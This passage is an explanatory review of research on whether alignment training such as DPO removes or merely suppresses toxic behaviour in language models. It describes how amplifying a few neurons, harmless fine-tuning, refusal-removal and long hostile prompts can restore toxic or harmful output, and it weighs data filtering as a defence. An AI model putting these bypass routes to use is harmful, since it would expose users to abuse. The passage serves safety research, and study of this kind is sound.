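If fine-tuning deleted a model's ability to write toxic text, the parts of the model that produce it should change or disappear. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for those parts in GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters), then examined them after preference training with DPO.

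They concentrated on the model's MLP layers, which adjust its activations as it processes each token. GPT-2 medium has 24 such layers with 4,096 neurons each. If x is the list of activations entering a layer, the layer's output is:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Each neuron i has a vector kᵢ, which determines what activates it, and a vector vᵢ, which it adds to the model's activations. The function σ converts the match between kᵢ and x into the strength mᵢ. Adding vᵢ makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely.

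To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments with toxicity labels. The probe gave them a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity, and they selected the 128 neurons whose vᵢ pointed closest to that direction. Some of these neurons promoted obscenities, and others promoted ordinary words of contempt, such as "arrogant", "losers", "coward" and "garbage".

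The researchers tested these vectors on 1,199 of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts most likely to provoke toxic text. Subtracting a single neuron's vector from the activations in the last layer lowered GPT-2's average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector contributed to toxic output.

The preference training used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2's normal continuation was the preferred answer, and a version steered towards toxicity was the rejected one. The dataset contained 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after about 6,000. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

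The model's parameters had barely changed. Lee and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and every value was above 0.99. The toxic vectors remained, but their neurons were less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the activations away from the patterns that triggered those neurons.

Lee and colleagues then made just seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost exactly its original value, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

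This is good evidence that the ability remained, but weaker evidence that DPO works mainly by making those neurons less active. Amplifying neurons that promote insults would probably make any model more toxic, whatever had made it polite. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation more directly on four models. In each original model, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its average level after DPO and changed nothing else. If reduced activity in these neurons explained the improvement, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did.

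| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The scores come from Detoxify, so GPT-2's starting value differs from the one in the earlier study. Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. The shifts in 52% to 58% of the neurons reduced toxicity and the shifts in the rest increased it, with a net reduction overall.

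When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and 85% to 94% as much as with DPO in the other two models. This method had an advantage because it left out the neurons that had moved in the wrong direction, but the result still supports the view that the effect is spread across many neurons.

Yang and colleagues also found that DPO hardly changed the vectors that the neurons add. The two studies disagree about how DPO lowers toxicity but agree that it leaves the model's toxic vocabulary in place. That is not necessarily a fault, since a model needs some representation of insults to recognise or discuss abuse.

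This is less certain for fine-tuning on curated answers. DPO penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this penalty keeps the changes small and scattered. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. They cite an experiment on artificial tasks in which fine-tuning made more concentrated changes in the later layers, but the original abilities still remained in the model. No one seems to have examined a PALMS model in this way, but 40 updates to a model with 175 billion parameters are unlikely to have erased much.

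### Harmless training that brings toxicity back

If a treatment only suppresses toxic output, further training for another purpose might undo it. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested this on six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft that had already been through post-training. They fine-tuned each model on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that contains no deliberately toxic text. They used LoRA, a method that takes little compute and trains a small number of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged.

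They then gave the models 2,400 prompts: 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 of its most toxic, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most likely token. They used a hate speech classifier to count the toxic continuations, so the results cover abuse of groups better than general rudeness.

| Model | Base model | After the developer's post-training | After Dolly |
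|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 returned almost to the rates of their base models, as one would expect if fine-tuning on Dolly had undone the developers' post-training and restored the original behaviour. Llama 2 hardly changed, but it had also benefited less than the others from post-training.

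The older Gemma model is harder to explain, because it ended up more toxic than its base model. Dolly may have made the models more likely to continue any text they received, which would increase toxicity in a test made up mostly of the openings of web texts. Fine-tuning the base models on Dolly would have shown how much of the increase came from the new training, but Hawkins and colleagues did not do this.

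Further fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Hawkins and colleagues also tested versions of the models that the public had adapted and shared. Two versions of Llama 3.1, adapted for Chinese and German, showed no clear change in toxicity. A version of Gemma 2 whose creator had tried to remove its refusals produced toxic text for 0.8% of prompts, slightly more than the original's 0.6%. A model can therefore stop refusing requests without becoming much more abusive, so findings about refusals don't necessarily apply to toxicity.

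Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets, including Dolly and Alpaca. To measure compliance with harmful requests, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the responses for harm from 1 to 5. Both models became less safe, and after training on Alpaca, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses received the worst rating.

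Adding safety examples to Alpaca helped only partly. The figure fell to 21.8% with 250 examples and was 22.1% with 1,000, still worse than before the fine-tuning. The damage was also uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weakest categories, so the average may be a poor guide to hateful language.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The model may forget that training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the problem worse, probably because they changed the parameters more. Developers can therefore reduce it by using lower learning rates and larger batches.

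Maini and colleagues saw the same phenomenon in 2025 after training on mathematics, and Kini and colleagues saw it in 2026 after training on examples of reasoning. Kini and colleagues' experiment is closer to that of Hawkins and colleagues because it also measured toxicity.

### Can a long enough prompt always bring toxicity out?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that reducing a behaviour is not enough to prevent it. They treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊:

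P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

One can think of P₋ as the model's knowledge of how abusive documents continue. A prompt s changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, so that the weight of the bad component becomes:

w(s) = αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)]

If the prompt is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊, the bad component can dominate the output even when α is tiny. For example, suppose the starting weight of P₋ equals the toxic share of the collection, which the illustrative filter from earlier cut from 2.1% to 0.22%.

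| How much likelier the prompt is under P₋ | Weight of P₋ without filtering | Weight of P₋ with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.1% | 0.22% |
| 10 times | 18% | 2.2% |
| 500 times | 91% | 52% |
| 10,000 times | 99.5% | 96% |

The filter still reduces the weight of the bad component by a factor of eight when the prompt is mildly hostile, but it makes almost no difference when the prompt is extremely hostile. This would explain why filtering remained effective on RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts average only 12 tokens. If so, filtering should help less when the same tests are repeated with longer hostile passages.

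Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They score every sentence for behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. They also assume that each sentence typical of P₋ is, on average, better evidence for P₋ than for P₊ by at least β on a logarithmic scale. Some prompt of the following number of sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small positive ε:

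n = (1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the necessary prompt only slightly, because the formula contains the logarithm of α. If α is one in 100 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 4.4 sentences. Making the bad component a hundred times rarer raises this to 5.3. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models on two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration.

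Other precautions also increase the length of prompt needed to elicit toxic output, but they do not remove the risk. A fixed instruction to behave well adds length in proportion to its own. Generating n answers and choosing the best adds (log n)/β sentences, or about 0.6 when n is 25 and β is 5. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so a user has to supply more text to outweigh them.

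Wolf and colleagues also tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text in prompts for the original. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They found a much smaller β for the version without preference training, and conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

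The proof relies on stronger assumptions than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem also requires the model to have a component that stays abusive from one sentence to the next. A model with a 1% chance of insulting someone in each sentence, regardless of what came before, has no such component, so the theorem does not apply to it and no prompt could raise that chance.

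Real models differ from this imaginary one. Perez and colleagues found that after a chatbot gave one offensive reply, it was more likely to give others. A mixture may therefore be a reasonable approximation for many models, though training could make the approximation less accurate, for example by teaching a model to become more careful as a conversation becomes more hostile.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Nobody can sample a real model's bad component, so they used a fine-tuned copy in its place. Their result concerns only the next sentence, and real behaviour is harder to score than the theory assumes. The proof also leaves out systems that check a model's output and can block it. It is best read as an explanation of why making toxic text rare may give little protection against a determined user, and it does not prove that every chatbot will fail in practice.

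### Why dangerous knowledge is easier to keep out

Filtering has had more lasting effects on factual knowledge than on toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing post-training safeguards could withstand.

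Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. But the same training quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text. One would expect this difference if filtering kept models from acquiring the knowledge and circuit breaking only suppressed it.

Filtering failed as a defence, however, when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer.

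The researchers expect filtering to work less well for toxicity. They tested models from Maini and colleagues' experiments and found that filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. A prompt containing a few examples could also get around the filtering. They speculate that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

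The evidence for this distinction is incomplete. Maini and colleagues used much smaller models, and most of their tests concerned harmful requests rather than abusive language. Filtering also clearly reduced toxic output in the experiments by Welbl and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues. The claim is more plausible if it is about how long the effect of filtering lasts rather than whether filtering works.

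Filtering is likely to work better against leaked telephone numbers than against insults. A ten-digit telephone number has ten billion possible values, and a model that has never seen the right one can't work it out from other numbers. But thousands of different sentences can serve as an insult, and a model can build many of them from grammar and vocabulary that it needs for other purposes.

Supplying the missing material is also much easier for toxicity. A user who puts a dangerous fact in a filtered model's prompt must already have that fact, and *Deep Ignorance* points out that such a user gains little from the model. But a few hostile words in a prompt can lead a model to write pages of new abuse. Retraining is cheaper too. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting good training data on biological threats could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Anyone can collect abusive comments from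 the web for almost nothing.

Some toxic language resembles factual knowledge in that a model is unlikely to produce it without having seen it. This includes slurs and the coded phrases that members of hate groups use among themselves. Filtering might keep these out of a model's output fairly reliably but do much less about insults made from ordinary words. To test this, researchers would have to count the two kinds separately, because a single toxicity score combines them.
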